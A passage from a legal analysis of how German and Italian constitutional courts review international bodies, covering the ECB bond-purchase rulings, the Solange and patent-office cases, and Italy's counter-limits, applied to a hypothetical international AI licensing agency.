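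The Federal Constitutional Court had more doubts about whether the EU was allowed to borrow in this way. According to the headnotes of *Act Ratifying the EU Own Resources Decision* (2022), it found only that the Own Resources Decision did not manifestly exceed the EU's powers, for four reasons: only the EU itself may borrow; it must use the money exclusively for tasks within its powers; the commitments are limited in time and amount; and the borrowed money may not exceed the EU's own revenue.

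The vote was six to one, as Verfassungsblog's *An early Christmas Gift from Karlsruhe?* (2022) reported. Justice Peter Müller dissented because he thought the majority had examined the EU's powers too superficially and should have referred the question to the Court of Justice. He also feared that an exception for the pandemic could become the first step towards a permanent transfer union, in which richer members regularly finance poorer ones. Lucke (2022), in *Federal Constitutional Court*, welcomed the principle that the EU may not generally finance its budget by borrowing, and recommended Müller's dissent to his readers.

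It is uncertain whether the EU could use the model again. Nguyen and van den Brink (2022), in *The Bundesverfassungsgericht’s NextGenerationEU Ruling*, conclude that the judgment constrains the EU less than some had feared but does not leave it free to borrow permanently. *Acquitted on the benefit of doubt but not proven innocent* attributes the uncertainty to the court's ambiguous reasoning.

### A limit that nobody has exceeded

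The court has never found a German commitment too large, and it is hard to imagine that it would, because a government would have to propose, and parliament approve, a sum that plainly threatened to make the federal budget unworkable for years. Critics conclude that the court describes a strict limit but allows every commitment. *Bundesverfassungsgericht auf dem Weg in die nationalegoistische Sackgasse* (2013), published by the German civil-liberties group Humanistische Union, argued that the corrections of 2012 barely addressed the real problem, which it saw as the loss of democracy in society.

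The usual reply, that the complainants lost but still changed the terms, is more convincing for the earlier cases than for the recovery-fund judgment. In 2011 the budget committee gained a right of consent that the statute had not given it, and in 2012 all the members of the ESM had to settle a disputed point in their treaty before Germany would join. *Of Winners and Losers*, by Dermine and Bobić, extends the reply to the 2022 recovery-fund judgment, arguing that the court's conditions keep the programme from ever becoming a real transfer union. However, the judges mostly listed limits that the EU decision already contained, which may restrain a future fund but changed nothing in the one under review.

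A right to vote on each rescue also protects parliament less than it seems to if parliament can no longer realistically refuse. Gauweiler raised this point about the aid to Cyprus in 2013. Under the ESM treaty, a decision in principle comes before negotiations on the terms. He argued that the Bundestag considered the principle of aid to Cyprus only after the terms were ready, when a refusal would have caused a diplomatic crisis. The court's conditions can guarantee members of parliament a vote and the information they need, but they cannot prevent governments from presenting them with a finished deal.

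## Ultra vires review: from Honeywell to the bond-purchase ruling

The Federal Constitutional Court had separated the complaints about the European Central Bank's bond purchases from the rescue-fund cases. The complainants claimed that the bank was using a power no parliament had given it, rather than that parliament had promised too much money. The court uses ultra vires review to examine such claims of unauthorized power.

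In ultra vires review, the judges ask whether Germany transferred the power, and in identity review they ask whether it could have done so. Both reviews follow from a principle set out in the Federal Constitutional Court's *Constitutional complaints and Organstreit proceedings against the OMT programme* (2016): EU law takes precedence in Germany only as far as the Basic Law permits a transfer and the approval act provides for one. If an EU body has exceeded its powers, the member states can amend the treaty and the German parliament can approve the amendment, which legalises the act afterwards, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the Judgment of the Second Senate of 5 May 2020* (2020). A breach of constitutional identity cannot be cured in a comparable way, because the eternity clause rules out the amendment as well.

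Complainants cannot challenge an EU body's act directly before Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. They must challenge what a German authority did because of the act, or failed to do about it.

### The Honeywell test

In February 2003 Honeywell, a car-parts supplier, hired a man on a contract that ran until the end of March 2004. He had reached 52, the age from which German law let employers offer fixed-term contracts without a particular reason. Parliament had lowered the age limit from 58 to help older unemployed people back into work. In *Mangold* (2005), the Court of Justice held that the rule discriminated by age and that national courts had to disregard it. Germany's Federal Labour Court did so and held that the man still had his job. Honeywell complained to the constitutional court that the Court of Justice had manifestly exceeded its powers.

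The complaint had some basis. Germany's deadline for implementing the EU directive on equal treatment had not passed when the parties signed the contract, and only two of 15 member states expressly banned age discrimination in their constitutions.

The Federal Constitutional Court rejected the complaint on 6 July 2010 and used the case to settle how it would conduct ultra vires review. According to its *Headnotes to the Order of the Second Senate of 6 July 2010* (2010), German judges can find an EU body's act ultra vires only if it manifestly exceeds the EU's powers and significantly shifts the division of powers to the member states' disadvantage. The Court of Justice must first have had the chance to interpret the treaties and rule on the act. It is also entitled to a "margin of error", so German judges may not replace its reading of a treaty merely because they find another defensible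 reading more convincing.

The judges meant the strict test to make conflicts rare without ruling them out. They worried that EU law would no longer apply uniformly if every national court could readily set aside EU acts. They also worried that if no national court could ever do so, the EU's own institutions would have the last word on what the member states had agreed, even where an interpretation amounted to a treaty amendment.

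Honeywell's complaint failed on the second condition. The judges held that even if the reasoning in *Mangold* was untenable, it had given the EU no new power, because the EU's legislative bodies had already adopted the ban on age discrimination at work, with a German representative taking part.

The Bundestag's *Europarechtliche Pruefungskompetenz des BVerfG* reports that Justice Landau, the only one of the eight judges to dissent, thought that the Court of Justice had exceeded its powers and that requiring a manifest and structural breach contradicted the purpose of the Lisbon judgment. Pechstein's *Zur Honeywell-Entscheidung des BVerfG vom 6.7.2010* describes the concern that the Constitutional Court had reduced its review to a rhetorical façade, a concern that the next major case did little to ease.

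### Crisis bonds and a reluctant acceptance

In September 2012 the European Central Bank announced it was prepared to buy the bonds of euro countries that had accepted a rescue programme. It would buy them from investors on the open market, because the EU treaties forbid it to lend to governments directly. The complainants argued that rescuing governments is economic policy, which the member states had largely kept for themselves, whereas the bank has power only over monetary policy. In January 2014 the Federal Constitutional Court referred a case to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg for the first time. The Court of Justice upheld the bond-buying programme in June 2015.

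In its final judgment of 21 June 2016, the Federal Constitutional Court expressed "serious objections" to the Court of Justice's answer. It said the Court of Justice had accepted the bank's account of its own aim without testing it. It also said the Court of Justice had failed to consider that an independent bank has weaker democratic legitimation, so courts should police the limits of its mandate more strictly. The German judges still accepted the answer, because the Court of Justice had derived binding limits on any purchases from the principle of proportionality. They held that, with those limits, the programme did not manifestly exceed the bank's powers.

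The Bundesbank could take part only if the purchases respected these limits. For instance, the central banks could not announce purchases in advance, had to limit the volume from the outset, and had to wait a minimum period after a government issued a bond before buying it. The limits have never been tested, since no bonds have been bought under the programme.

### The bond programme and the answer from Luxembourg

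The European Central Bank did buy bonds under a much larger programme, the Public Sector Purchase Programme, launched in March 2015 when inflation was far below the bank's target of just under 2 per cent. By buying government bonds from investors, the euro area's central banks increased the money supply and lowered interest rates, which they expected to encourage spending and raise prices. They had bought bonds worth €2,088.1 billion by November 2019, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *ECB decisions on the Public Sector Purchase Programme exceed EU competences* (2020).

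Peter Gauweiler, Bernd Lucke and more than 1,700 others complained that the German government and the Bundestag had done nothing to stop the bond-purchase programme. The constitutional court referred questions to the Court of Justice in July 2017 and received its answer, the *Weiss* judgment, on 11 December 2018.

As the Federal Constitutional Court summarises that judgment, the Court of Justice classified the programme by its aim and its instruments. The programme was monetary policy because it aimed to raise inflation and the treaties expressly allow the bank to trade in bonds. It also made borrowing cheaper for governments, as the bank had foreseen, but a central bank can hardly influence prices without affecting interest rates, and it could not do its job if foreseeable economic effects turned a measure into economic policy.

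The Court of Justice then considered whether the programme was proportionate. It found no manifest error in the bank's views that the purchases would work and that no milder measure would have been enough. It also held that the bank had weighed the interests involved, but the only disadvantage the Court discussed in substance was the risk that central banks might lose money on the bonds.

### Why the German judges refused to follow

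On 5 May 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court held, by seven votes to one, that this part of the *Weiss* judgment was not comprehensible and therefore did not bind anyone in Germany. The German word, *nachvollziehbar*, describes reasoning that a reader can follow, but the judges were objecting to the method of *Weiss* rather than its clarity. They considered the method so deficient that the result was objectively arbitrary and therefore outside the margin of error.

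The judges' main objection concerned the last step of the proportionality test. In German law, a measure must be suitable for its aim, necessary, and appropriate, meaning that its benefits must justify its harm. The judges regarded this weighing as the core of the test and found it almost entirely missing from *Weiss*. The programme had affected public debt, savings, pensions and house prices, and had kept companies in business that would otherwise have failed. The Court of Justice had treated these effects as legally irrelevant.

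The German judges relied on proportionality to keep the European Central Bank within its mandate. Monetary and economic policy overlap, and a large bond purchase belongs partly to both. If the bank's stated aim is enough to make a purchase monetary policy, the bank can in effect choose its own powers. The judges would accept a generous reading of its mandate only if someone then examined how far the measure intruded on economic policy. The Court of Justice had instead given the bank wide discretion and reviewed its decisions only for manifest errors. In the German court's view, this allowed the bank to extend its powers gradually without a treaty amendment, and possibly without anyone noticing.

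They also accused the Court of Justice of inconsistency. In cases on indirect discrimination or barriers to trade, it looks at a rule's practical effects as well as its stated aims. It had given no reason for treating the central bank differently.

After setting *Weiss* aside, the German judges reviewed the bank's decisions themselves. In them, the bank stated that inflation was still below target and that no less intrusive means were available, but it neither forecast the wider economic effects nor assessed whether the expected benefit justified them. The judges also found no sign in press releases or officials' speeches that the bank had ever weighed the two. For that reason alone, they held that it had exceeded its mandate.

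The court said it could not tell whether the purchases themselves were disproportionate until the bank had explained its reasoning. It rejected the complaint that the programme was a disguised way of lending to governments. It had considerable doubts about how the Court of Justice had dealt with that point, but found that court's conclusion tenable, mainly because the central banks could buy no more than a third of any bond issue and had to divide their purchases between countries according to a fixed key. It also found that the programme did not touch constitutional identity. The programme would have done so if the bank had made the national central banks share losses on each other's government bonds, since the Bundestag might then have had to pay for other states' defaults.

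It is doubtful that this breach was manifest, as the Honeywell test requires. The judges held that a breach can be manifest even if establishing it takes careful and detailed reasoning, and even if some scholars think the act lawful. That rule is reasonable for complicated subjects, but it makes the requirement a much weaker safeguard than it appeared to be in 2010. The German judges also criticised the Court of Justice for looking only for manifest errors, although their own test limited them in the same way.

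### Three months

The judgment obliged the government and the Bundestag to work towards a proportionality assessment by the European Central Bank. It also forbade German constitutional bodies, authorities and courts to help prepare or carry out ultra vires acts. The Bundesbank therefore had to stop buying bonds under the programme after a transitional period of at most three months, and plan the sale of those it held, unless the European Central Bank adopted a new decision showing that the programme was proportionate.

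The EU's institutions reacted quickly. On 8 May the Court of Justice stated that it alone can rule that an EU institution has broken EU law, and two days later the President of the Commission said that the Court always has the final word on EU law, according to European Sources Online's *BVerfG Judgment regarding ECB’s Public Sector Purchase Programme (PSPP)*.

The central bank never formally replied to the German court, but it supplied what the judges had asked for. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the Order of the Second Senate of 29 April 2021* (2021) give the chronology. The bank's Governing Council discussed the programme's side effects at its meeting on 3 and 4 June 2020 and later published an account of the discussion. On 24 June it allowed the Bundesbank to pass further documents to the German government in confidence. The finance ministry received them on 26 June,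 concluded that they showed the bank had done the required weighing, and forwarded eight confidential documents to the Bundestag the same day. Members could read them that weekend in the Bundestag's secret records office. On 2 July the Bundestag resolved by a broad majority that the bank had met the court's requirements, and the Bundesbank carried on buying bonds. The right-wing AfD voted against the resolution and the Left party abstained. Several other members objected that the documents were in English, partly classified, and not good enough.

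Gauweiler and Lucke's group then asked the constitutional court to enforce its judgment. Lucke's group wanted to see the confidential documents, and Gauweiler wanted the court to order the Bundesbank to leave the programme. The court dismissed both applications on 29 April 2021. It held that an enforcement order cannot deal with measures taken after the original judgment, because judging them would require a new constitutional analysis. *The Weiss/PSPP story* (Klamert, 2021) notes that the judges added that the applications would have been unfounded in any case.

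Bündnis Bürgerwille's *Alliance citizens will regrets decision of the Federal Constitutional Court* (2021), a statement by a campaign group that supported the complaints, called the documents a sign of disregard for the court and complained that most of them were secret. The complaint about secrecy seems exaggerated, because several had been declassified by the end of June 2020, and in August the Bundesbank named only three that it could not share. But the complainants, who had won their case, never saw all the evidence that was supposed to remedy the fault the court had found.

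In June 2021 the Commission opened infringement proceedings against Germany, the procedure for taking a member state to the Court of Justice for breaking EU law. It closed them that December, after the German government had formally recognised the precedence of EU law and the authority of the Court of Justice, and had promised to use all the means at its disposal to prevent another such ruling. The government cannot instruct the judges in Karlsruhe, so it could not guarantee that outcome, but it can press an EU body to explain itself before a complaint reaches judgment.

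### Was proportionality the right test?

The most common legal criticism of the judgment is that a disproportionate bond purchase is a bad use of a power the bank has, so it may be unlawful but is not ultra vires. Article 5 of the EU Treaty supports this criticism by providing that the principle of conferral governs the limits of the EU's powers, while proportionality governs their use. *Discours de la méthode* (2020), a review of the judgment by a Munich lawyer, adds that the judges never asked whether EU law requires a body to include such a full weighing of interests in its published reasons.

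The German judges could answer that the Court of Justice had itself used proportionality to keep the earlier crisis programme within the bank's mandate. They were also right that a body's description of its own aims cannot settle what it is allowed to do. But the outcome favours the critics. The same purchases became acceptable once the bank had documented its reasoning, and a body cannot gain a power it lacks by giving reasons. The bank's failure looks more like a breach of a duty to explain than an excess of power.

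The 2020 ruling could have seriously harmed the uniformity of EU law. Under the programme, a national central bank could buy only its own country's government bonds. If the Bundesbank had withdrawn, purchases of German bonds would largely have stopped while purchases of other countries' bonds continued, unless another central bank had stepped in. Less patient courts can also use the German Constitutional Court's precedent, and in December 2025 the Court of Justice ruled against Poland over its constitutional tribunal's defiance of EU law. Yet forbidding national review altogether would leave the EU's judges to decide how far their own powers reach. The German approach is tolerable as long as findings that EU bodies exceeded their powers remain very rare and leave time for a solution, as the 2020 ruling did.

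The judges were more convincing on the need for an outside check. They argued that independence protects how the European Central Bank uses its powers but does not entitle it to decide how far those powers extend. They cited a 2018 Court of Justice judgment on church employers, which held that reviewing a legal condition is pointless if, in cases of doubt, the organisation bound by it decides whether it has complied. *Weiss* illustrated the problem. The central banks had to wait before buying a newly issued bond, but kept the length of the wait secret. The Court of Justice was content to know that it was measured in days rather than weeks, and did not ask for the further details the ECB had offered.

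In the end, though, the German finance ministry and parliament provided the outside check. The ministry reached its conclusion on the day it received the documents, and parliament took six days. Both had a stake in the outcome, since low interest rates also made the German government's borrowing cheaper. The constitutional court had insisted that a court must be able to review the bank's reasons, but it never fully reviewed the reasons it had asked for.

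### Reasons that weigh side effects

The judgment concerned a central bank and a provision of EU law, so anything it implies for other expert bodies is inference. The underlying concern is more general, because any technical body with a narrow mandate can take decisions with large effects in fields where it has no mandate. The German judges required the central bank to identify such effects, weigh them against the expected benefit, and record this in a form that a court can check. They did not require it to avoid the effects, which would often be impossible. They also expected fuller reasons as a measure grows and continues, because its side effects accumulate.

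Suppose the example agency's board lowers its licensing threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations. If the board recorded only that smaller training runs had become dangerous and that no milder measure would be enough, its decision would resemble the central bank's decision of 2015. To meet the German standard, it would also have to estimate how many more companies and university groups would need a licence, how much the delay would harm them, and whether the rule would favour the largest developers. It would then have to explain why the gain in safety justified these effects. The judges would probably not impose their own view of the right balance, since they accepted that the central bank has room for judgement and declined to say how much weight falling savings or rising house prices deserved.

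Some of the agency's reasons would be dangerous to publish, for instance if they described how a model could help an attacker. The events of 2020 suggest that a public summary, with confidential papers for the government and parliament, may be enough in practice. It would be safer for the agency to write its reasons when it makes the decision than to assemble them under a three-month deadline.

### A body with no court of its own

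Under the Honeywell test, German judges wait for the Court of Justice to rule and defer to its ruling within a margin of error. An international agency might have no such court, and the Federal Constitutional Court has not decided how ultra vires review would work in that case.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court would very probably claim the power to review the agency. In the Honeywell order, its judges cited the court's decisions on Eurocontrol and NATO, as well as EU cases, to support the rule that a body may not extend its own powers.

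The strictness of the review is harder to predict. It might be stricter without an international court, because the margin of error belongs to a court that has examined the matter independently. The German judges would have no ruling to wait for or defer to, and would apply their own reading of the treaty, as they did in 2020 after setting *Weiss* aside. In the NATO cases, however, they had no international court to consult either, and they still gave the governments a great deal of leeway. That leeway was tied to defence, so stricter review seems more likely for an agency that refuses licences to private developers, although the judges might keep the requirement of a manifest breach out of respect for Germany's treaty partners.

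If the German court held that the board had no power to lower the threshold, German authorities could not enforce the new limit, and a company in Munich could start a training run that the agency still prohibited in Paris. In the EU, the Court of Justice can give all members one interpretation before a national court acts. The agency's members would have no such court, and courts in several countries might read the same clause differently. An independent tribunal with authority to interpret the treaty and answer questions from national courts would reduce that risk. German judges could also defer to its decisions if it examined the board's claims about its own powers instead of just accepting them.

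## Equivalent protection of fundamental rights

If an international body without its own court violates the rights of the people or companies it regulates, German courts cannot annul its decision, and perhaps nobody else can either. The Federal Constitutional Court therefore makes every transfer conditional on equivalent protection, meaning that the body must protect fundamental rights to a standard broadly comparable with Germany's. It developed this condition in three disputes over imports and exports.

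### From maize to bananas

A German trading company obtained a licence to export 20,000 tonnes of maize semolina, used only part of it, and lost a deposit of DM 17,026.47 under European Community rules. The Court of Justice upheld the rules in 1970. The administrative court in Frankfurt still thought they violated the Basic Law and referred them to the constitutional court.

In its *Order of 29 May 1974* (1974), known as *Solange I* from the German for "as long as", the Federal Constitutional Court accepted the referral by five votes to three. It held that German courts could refer Community rules for review as long as the Community lacked a catalogue of fundamental rights that a parliament had adopted and that matched the Basic Law's. The judges acknowledged that the Court of Justice had been favourable to fundamental rights, but thought its case law alone could not provide lasting certainty.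 They claimed no power to annul a Community rule, only to stop German authorities from applying it. The company still lost, because the court found the deposit compatible with the Basic Law.

In 1976 another company wanted to import 1,000 tonnes of preserved mushrooms from Taiwan. A German agency refused the licence because the Commission had restricted such imports to protect the Community market, and the Court of Justice again upheld the rules. In the Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the Order of the Second Senate of 22 October 1986* (1986), or *Solange II*, the judges unanimously decided that they would no longer review Community legislation against German fundamental rights as long as the Community, and above all the Court of Justice, generally gave those rights essentially equivalent protection.

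The Community still had no binding catalogue of rights. But the Court of Justice had begun to derive rights from the members' constitutions in its *Nold* judgment, two weeks before *Solange I*. It had since recognised rights to property, religious freedom and equal treatment, and a duty to give reasons. The Community's institutions had promised in 1977 to respect fundamental rights, and every member state had joined the European Convention on Human Rights. The German judges accepted these developments in place of the catalogue they had demanded. They conceded that the protection might have gaps, but gave more weight to the general attitude of the Court of Justice.

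The banana case showed how hard it had become to reopen the question of equivalent protection. Until 1993, Germany could import large quantities of bananas duty-free. An EU regulation then set a quota for most imports from outside Europe and reserved 30 per cent of it for firms that had traded in European bananas or in traditional imports from certain African, Caribbean and Pacific countries. The regulation also imposed a levy of 850 ecus a tonne on bananas from Latin America and other third countries beyond the quota. Nineteen companies of the Atlanta group, which had imported an average of 410,000 tonnes a year, sued over the limits on their imports. After the Court of Justice upheld the regulation, the Frankfurt court referred the case to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court in 1996.

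According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the Order of the Second Senate of 7 June 2000* (2000), the referral was inadmissible. A court or complainant must show in detail, through a comparison like the one in *Solange II*, that European protection has generally fallen below its 1986 level. Proving that one regulation violates one company's rights is not enough. The German court has not yet found that the EU has fallen below that level. Since 2019 it has tested how German authorities apply fully harmonised EU law against the EU's own Charter of Fundamental Rights, but this review does not help anyone against a body outside the EU.

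### Access to courts

Article 19(4) of the Basic Law guarantees access to the courts for anyone whose rights are violated by public authority. In its 1981 order on Eurocontrol's air-traffic charges, the Federal Constitutional Court held that this covers only German public authority. International bodies can operate in Germany only if German authorities cooperate with them or at least tolerate them. The judges reasoned that if this made the bodies' acts German, hardly any public authority would count as foreign. They also held that German courts did not have to step in where a body's own legal protection was inadequate. The only remaining question was whether Germany had exceeded the limits of Article 24(1) by joining such a body. In this case it had not, because airlines could sue in Belgium.

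In its Maastricht judgment of 1993, the German Federal Constitutional Court expressly departed from the view that it protects fundamental rights only against German authorities. It held that it also protects people in Germany against the acts of international bodies, because those acts affect them too. It described its relationship with the European Court of Justice as cooperation, in which the Court of Justice protects rights in each case and the German court guarantees the general standard of protection.

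The German court has partly withdrawn that promise. Since 2016 it has refused complaints directly against EU acts, and in 2022 it extended this rule to other supranational organisations. It now examines their conduct only as a preliminary question, in a complaint about the approval act or about German inaction.

### School fees and patents

Equivalent protection matters more for small bodies than for the EU, which has an established court. Many international organisations are immune from suit in national courts and offer at most an internal appeals board.

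In 2003 the European Schools, which mainly teach the children of EU staff, raised some fees by more than 30 per cent. Several parents in Frankfurt who did not work for the EU thought this excessive. The schools' Complaints Board said it had no jurisdiction, and the German courts then held that they had none either. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Effective protection of fundamental rights must be guaranteed* (2018), a press release on its order of 24 July, sets a demanding standard that requires, among other things, that an international tribunal actually exercise its jurisdiction. The parents still lost because they had not addressed the German courts' reasons or shown that the Board's refusal was more than a single error. Neither the Board nor Germany's highest civil court decided whether the increase was excessive.

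The European Patent Office grants patents for 38 states. A company whose patent the Office refuses or revokes can appeal only to boards within the same organisation. Between 2010 and 2015, companies that had lost patents wholly or partly lodged five complaints with Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. They argued that the boards were not independent and had denied them a fair hearing. The court dismissed all five complaints as inadmissible (*Headnotes to the order of the Second Senate of 8 November 2022*, 2022).

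Companies from Australia, the United States, Switzerland and the United Kingdom failed at the outset because the Basic Law's substantive rights protect only companies based in Germany or, if they have a sufficient link to Germany, elsewhere in the EU. An American AI developer would face the same obstacle in a complaint about the example agency, but a subsidiary with its real headquarters in Germany probably would not. None of the companies could rely on the German rights to be heard and to a lawful judge, since these bind only German courts. They had also challenged the Office's decisions directly, even after the reporting judge warned them in 2018 that this might no longer be possible.

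The judges still examined the boards. Until 2016 a vice-president of the Office headed them, took instructions from its president and in practice also chaired the highest board. The president proposed the boards' members for five-year terms, gave an opinion on their reappointment and could propose disciplinary action against them. The judges saw "some arguments" that this arrangement had fallen below the minimum standard. A reform in 2016 moved the boards into a separate unit under their own president, who answers only to the member states' representatives and has since taken over most of these powers. The judges thought this largely cured the defects, which the companies had not discussed in any detail.

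This reasoning did little to help companies whose appeals the old boards had decided, some of them as early as 2009. The constitutional court took 12 years to decide the oldest complaint, and by then it was assessing boards that had changed since those decisions. Kluwer Patent Blog's *German Federal Constitutional Court dismisses appeals against the EPO's system of appeals* (2023) criticised the ruling and concluded that Germany, having joined the system, now had to accept it.

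### What the minimum standard requires

The 2022 order contains the court's fullest account of the legal protection an international body must offer, and a drafter can use that account as a checklist. The judges derived the requirements from the Basic Law, read in light of the European Convention on Human Rights and the EU Charter, and said they assess an appeal system as a whole.

| Requirement | What the body must provide | What the judges tolerate |
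|---|---|---|
| Independent reviewers | A tribunal separate from the officials it reviews, whose members take no instructions and are secure in office | Fixed, renewable terms and some executive influence on appointments |
| Access for those affected | A review of both facts and law, without unreasonable obstacles | A single level of appeal |
| A hearing | A chance to comment on the facts, law and evidence, with a lawyer of one's choice | Procedures that differ from German ones |
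| Reasons | Reasons that let the losing party understand the decision and use any further appeal | Under German law alone, a final decision without reasons |
| A remedy that binds | Decisions that impose effective sanctions for violations | Different forms of sanction |

Germany's Basic Law does not require courts to give reasons for decisions that cannot be appealed, but the European Court of Human Rights and the Court of Justice of the European Union do. The German Constitutional Court takes both courts' case law into account, so it could find that a treaty allowing its tribunal to omit reasons does not provide equivalent protection.

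A worldwide agency would also have members that had not joined the European Convention. In the schools case, the judges treated effective legal protection as part of the schools' own law because all the participating states had joined the Convention. Without that shared membership, the agency's treaty would probably have to write the rights out.

### Strasbourg and Luxembourg

The European Court of Human Rights developed a similar test. *Waite and Kennedy* (1999) concerned two men who worked at the European Space Agency's centre in Darmstadt and could not sue the agency in German labour courts because of its immunity. The court accepted the immunity, mainly because the men had reasonable alternative means of protecting their rights, including the agency's own appeals board. In *Bosphorus* (2005), about an aircraft that Ireland had impounded under EU sanctions on Yugoslavia, the court held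 that it would presume a state had complied with the Convention if the state had no discretion under an organisation's rules and the organisation provided equivalent protection of rights. A complainant can rebut the presumption by showing that protection was manifestly deficient in their case.

The Court of Justice was less deferential to the United Nations. In *Kadi* (2008), a Saudi businessman challenged an EU regulation that froze his assets because a Security Council committee had listed him as a terrorism suspect. Nobody had shown him the evidence or heard him. The Court annulled the regulation as far as it concerned him and gave the EU three months to correct the procedure. It held that the EU had to respect fundamental rights even when carrying out a UN listing.

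### A decision based on secret evidence

The example agency might refuse a company in Munich a training licence because a member state's intelligence service reports that foreign spies have access to the company's network. Showing the company the report might expose the source, but without seeing it the company cannot point out anything that is wrong or out of date.

The German rulings on schools and patents do not cover this situation, so the answer has to come from related cases. In 1999 the Federal Constitutional Court held that German authorities may not keep files from the judges where effective legal protection depends on them. But the judges may read such files without showing them to the other party if this improves that party's protection. The Court of Justice ruled similarly in a second *Kadi* judgment in 2013. Judges may accept that some evidence must stay secret from the person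 concerned, who should then receive a summary where possible, but an authority cannot rely on evidence it also withholds from the judges.

On this basis, the agency could probably use secret evidence if its tribunal saw the whole report and the company learned enough to answer the main allegation. The agency would probably fail the test if the intelligence service could veto disclosure to the tribunal, as services often require when they share information. A real opportunity for the company to comment is even more important because the subject is technical. The 2022 order cites a Strasbourg ruling that courts must examine this opportunity especially carefully when decisive evidence comes from a technical field the judges do not know.

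### Wrongs that a general standard lets pass

Even if the agency wrongly withheld the report from its tribunal, the company might have no remedy before Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. In *Solange II*, the court said that even a proven denial of a hearing by the Court of Justice in a single case would not call Germany's approval act into question. The patent order confirms that isolated violations leave an approval act valid. Only a structural defect that stems from the act itself can make it unconstitutional. The government and the Bundestag must oppose lesser violations, but they have wide discretion in how they do so. They breach this duty only if they do nothing or take plainly inadequate measures. One objection is that fundamental rights belong to individuals, and the agency's good general record does not help a company wrongly refused a licence.

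The reply goes back to the Eurocontrol order, in which the judges warned that domestic review could hamper a common institution, particularly if protection differed between member states. If courts in 38 countries could each disregard a patent decision they thought unfair, the single procedure would lose much of its purpose. A licensing agency would be even more exposed, because a developer that was refused a licence could move its training run to a country whose courts had rejected the refusal.

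This reply is convincing where an independent tribunal can correct individual mistakes. It is much weaker where the only tribunal has refused to hear the case, as happened to the parents in Frankfurt. The *Bosphorus* exception for manifest deficiency shows that a court can combine a general presumption with some protection in the individual case. The Strasbourg court has used the exception sparingly, and first found the presumption rebutted in a 2021 case about a European arrest warrant. But national courts applying the same exception could disagree about which failures were manifest, a problem that Strasbourg avoids as a single court with one standard. A treaty can reduce the need for national review by letting its own tribunal reopen a case after a serious procedural error, as the European Patent Convention does.

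## Italy: the counter-limits

While the German rule on equivalent protection depends on an international body's general record, Italy's Constitutional Court asks whether a specific international rule, as applied to the people in the case, violates a supreme principle of the constitution or an inviolable right. Italian lawyers call these principles and rights counter-limits because they limit the limitations of sovereignty that Italy has accepted. The court has used them to keep two rulings from taking effect in Italy, one by the International Court of Justice and one by the Court of Justice of the European Union.

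### Article 11 and three disputes over farm trade

In Article 11 of the 1948 constitution, Italy renounces war and agrees, on equal terms with other states, to the limitations of sovereignty needed for an order of peace and justice among nations. The drafters had the United Nations in mind, but Italy later relied on the same provision to join the European Communities.

In *Frontini* (Judgment 183/1973), importers objected to levies that Community regulations had imposed on farm products, because under the constitution only a statute can impose charges. The court upheld the levies, holding that parliament could approve the Community's founding treaty by ordinary statute because Article 11 permits limits on sovereignty. But it added that Article 11 gave the Community no power to violate the constitution's fundamental principles or inalienable human rights. If the Community claimed such a power,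 the court would review whether the treaty was still compatible with those principles and rights. Verfassungsblog (2017) dates the counter-limits doctrine to this judgment. The threat was hard to carry out because it seemed to put the whole treaty at risk.

In *Granital* (Judgment 170/1984), the Constitutional Court required all Italian judges to set aside statutes that conflict with directly applicable Community law, without first referring the question to it. Francesco Viganò, a judge of the court, describes two cases that it kept for itself. One is the "improbable" event that Community law violates the core of fundamental principles and rights. The other, which he says scholars often forget, is a statute passed by the Italian parliament to stop Italy from observing the essential principles of the treaty.

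In *Fragd* (Judgment 232/1989), the Italian Constitutional Court held that it could test a single treaty provision, as the Community's institutions interpret and apply it, against supreme principles. This made the doctrine usable, because the court could now refuse one rule without calling the whole treaty into question. The case arose after the Court of Justice had declared certain charges on farm trade invalid, but only for the future, so a company that had already paid could not recover its money. The Italian court objected that the right to a judge means little if winning changes nothing for the party who went to court, but it dismissed the question as irrelevant to Fragd's own case. It later said that the judgment had led the Court of Justice to change its practice.

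Until 2014 the court had rarely enforced the doctrine. In 1982 it applied supreme principles to an international agreement, annulling part of the statute that implemented the 1929 Concordat with the Holy See. That part had let Italian courts enforce Church dispensations from unconsummated marriages. But the court had never refused to follow an international court's judgment.

### Judgment 238/2014

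In 2004 the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest ordinary court, allowed victims of Nazi crimes to sue Germany in Italy. Germany took Italy to the International Court of Justice, which ruled on 3 February 2012 that a state is immune from such claims in foreign courts, even for grave crimes its forces committed during a war. The International Court acknowledged that immunity might leave the victims without legal redress, and suggested new negotiations. The Court of Cassation then reversed its position. In January 2013 parliament passed a statute that required judges to dismiss these claims and allowed final judgments against Germany to be reopened.

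Three claims still before the Tribunal of Florence concerned men whom German troops had seized in Italy in 1943 and 1944. One survived Mauthausen. Another died in a camp at Kahla in Thuringia and, according to the Red Cross, lies in a mass grave with 6,000 other prisoners. The tribunal asked the Constitutional Court whether it had to turn the claimants away.

The court answered on 22 October 2014, and Italyspractice's *CC Judgment 238/2014* gives its reasoning in English. The judges accepted the International Court of Justice's reading of the law on immunity, which they said no Italian court could re-examine. Article 10 of the constitution automatically incorporates generally recognised international rules and gives them constitutional rank, but in the judges' view it does not incorporate a rule that violates a supreme principle. The government argued that state immunity was exempt from review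 because it was older than the constitution. The judges replied that the court had reviewed statutes older than the constitution since its first judgment in 1956, and they saw no reason to treat international custom differently.

The supreme principle in this case was the right to a judge in Article 24, which the court read together with the protection of inviolable rights in Article 2. The court had previously accepted that state immunity can limit this right where a public interest prevails. Here, however, the victims lost the right entirely, since Germany had confirmed that they had no other judicial remedy. The judges also found no public interest that could justify the loss. They reasoned that immunity protects the governmental functions of a foreign state, and that deportation, slave labour and massacre are not among them.

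This last step is the weakest part of the judgment. The International Court of Justice had just decided that immunity does cover such acts, and the Italian judges had promised to accept its reading. Their argument works only as a statement about what deserves protection under the Italian constitution. The judges also hoped to influence international law. They recalled that immunity covered everything a state did until Italian and Belgian courts began to deny it for commercial dealings in the early twentieth century and other countries followed.

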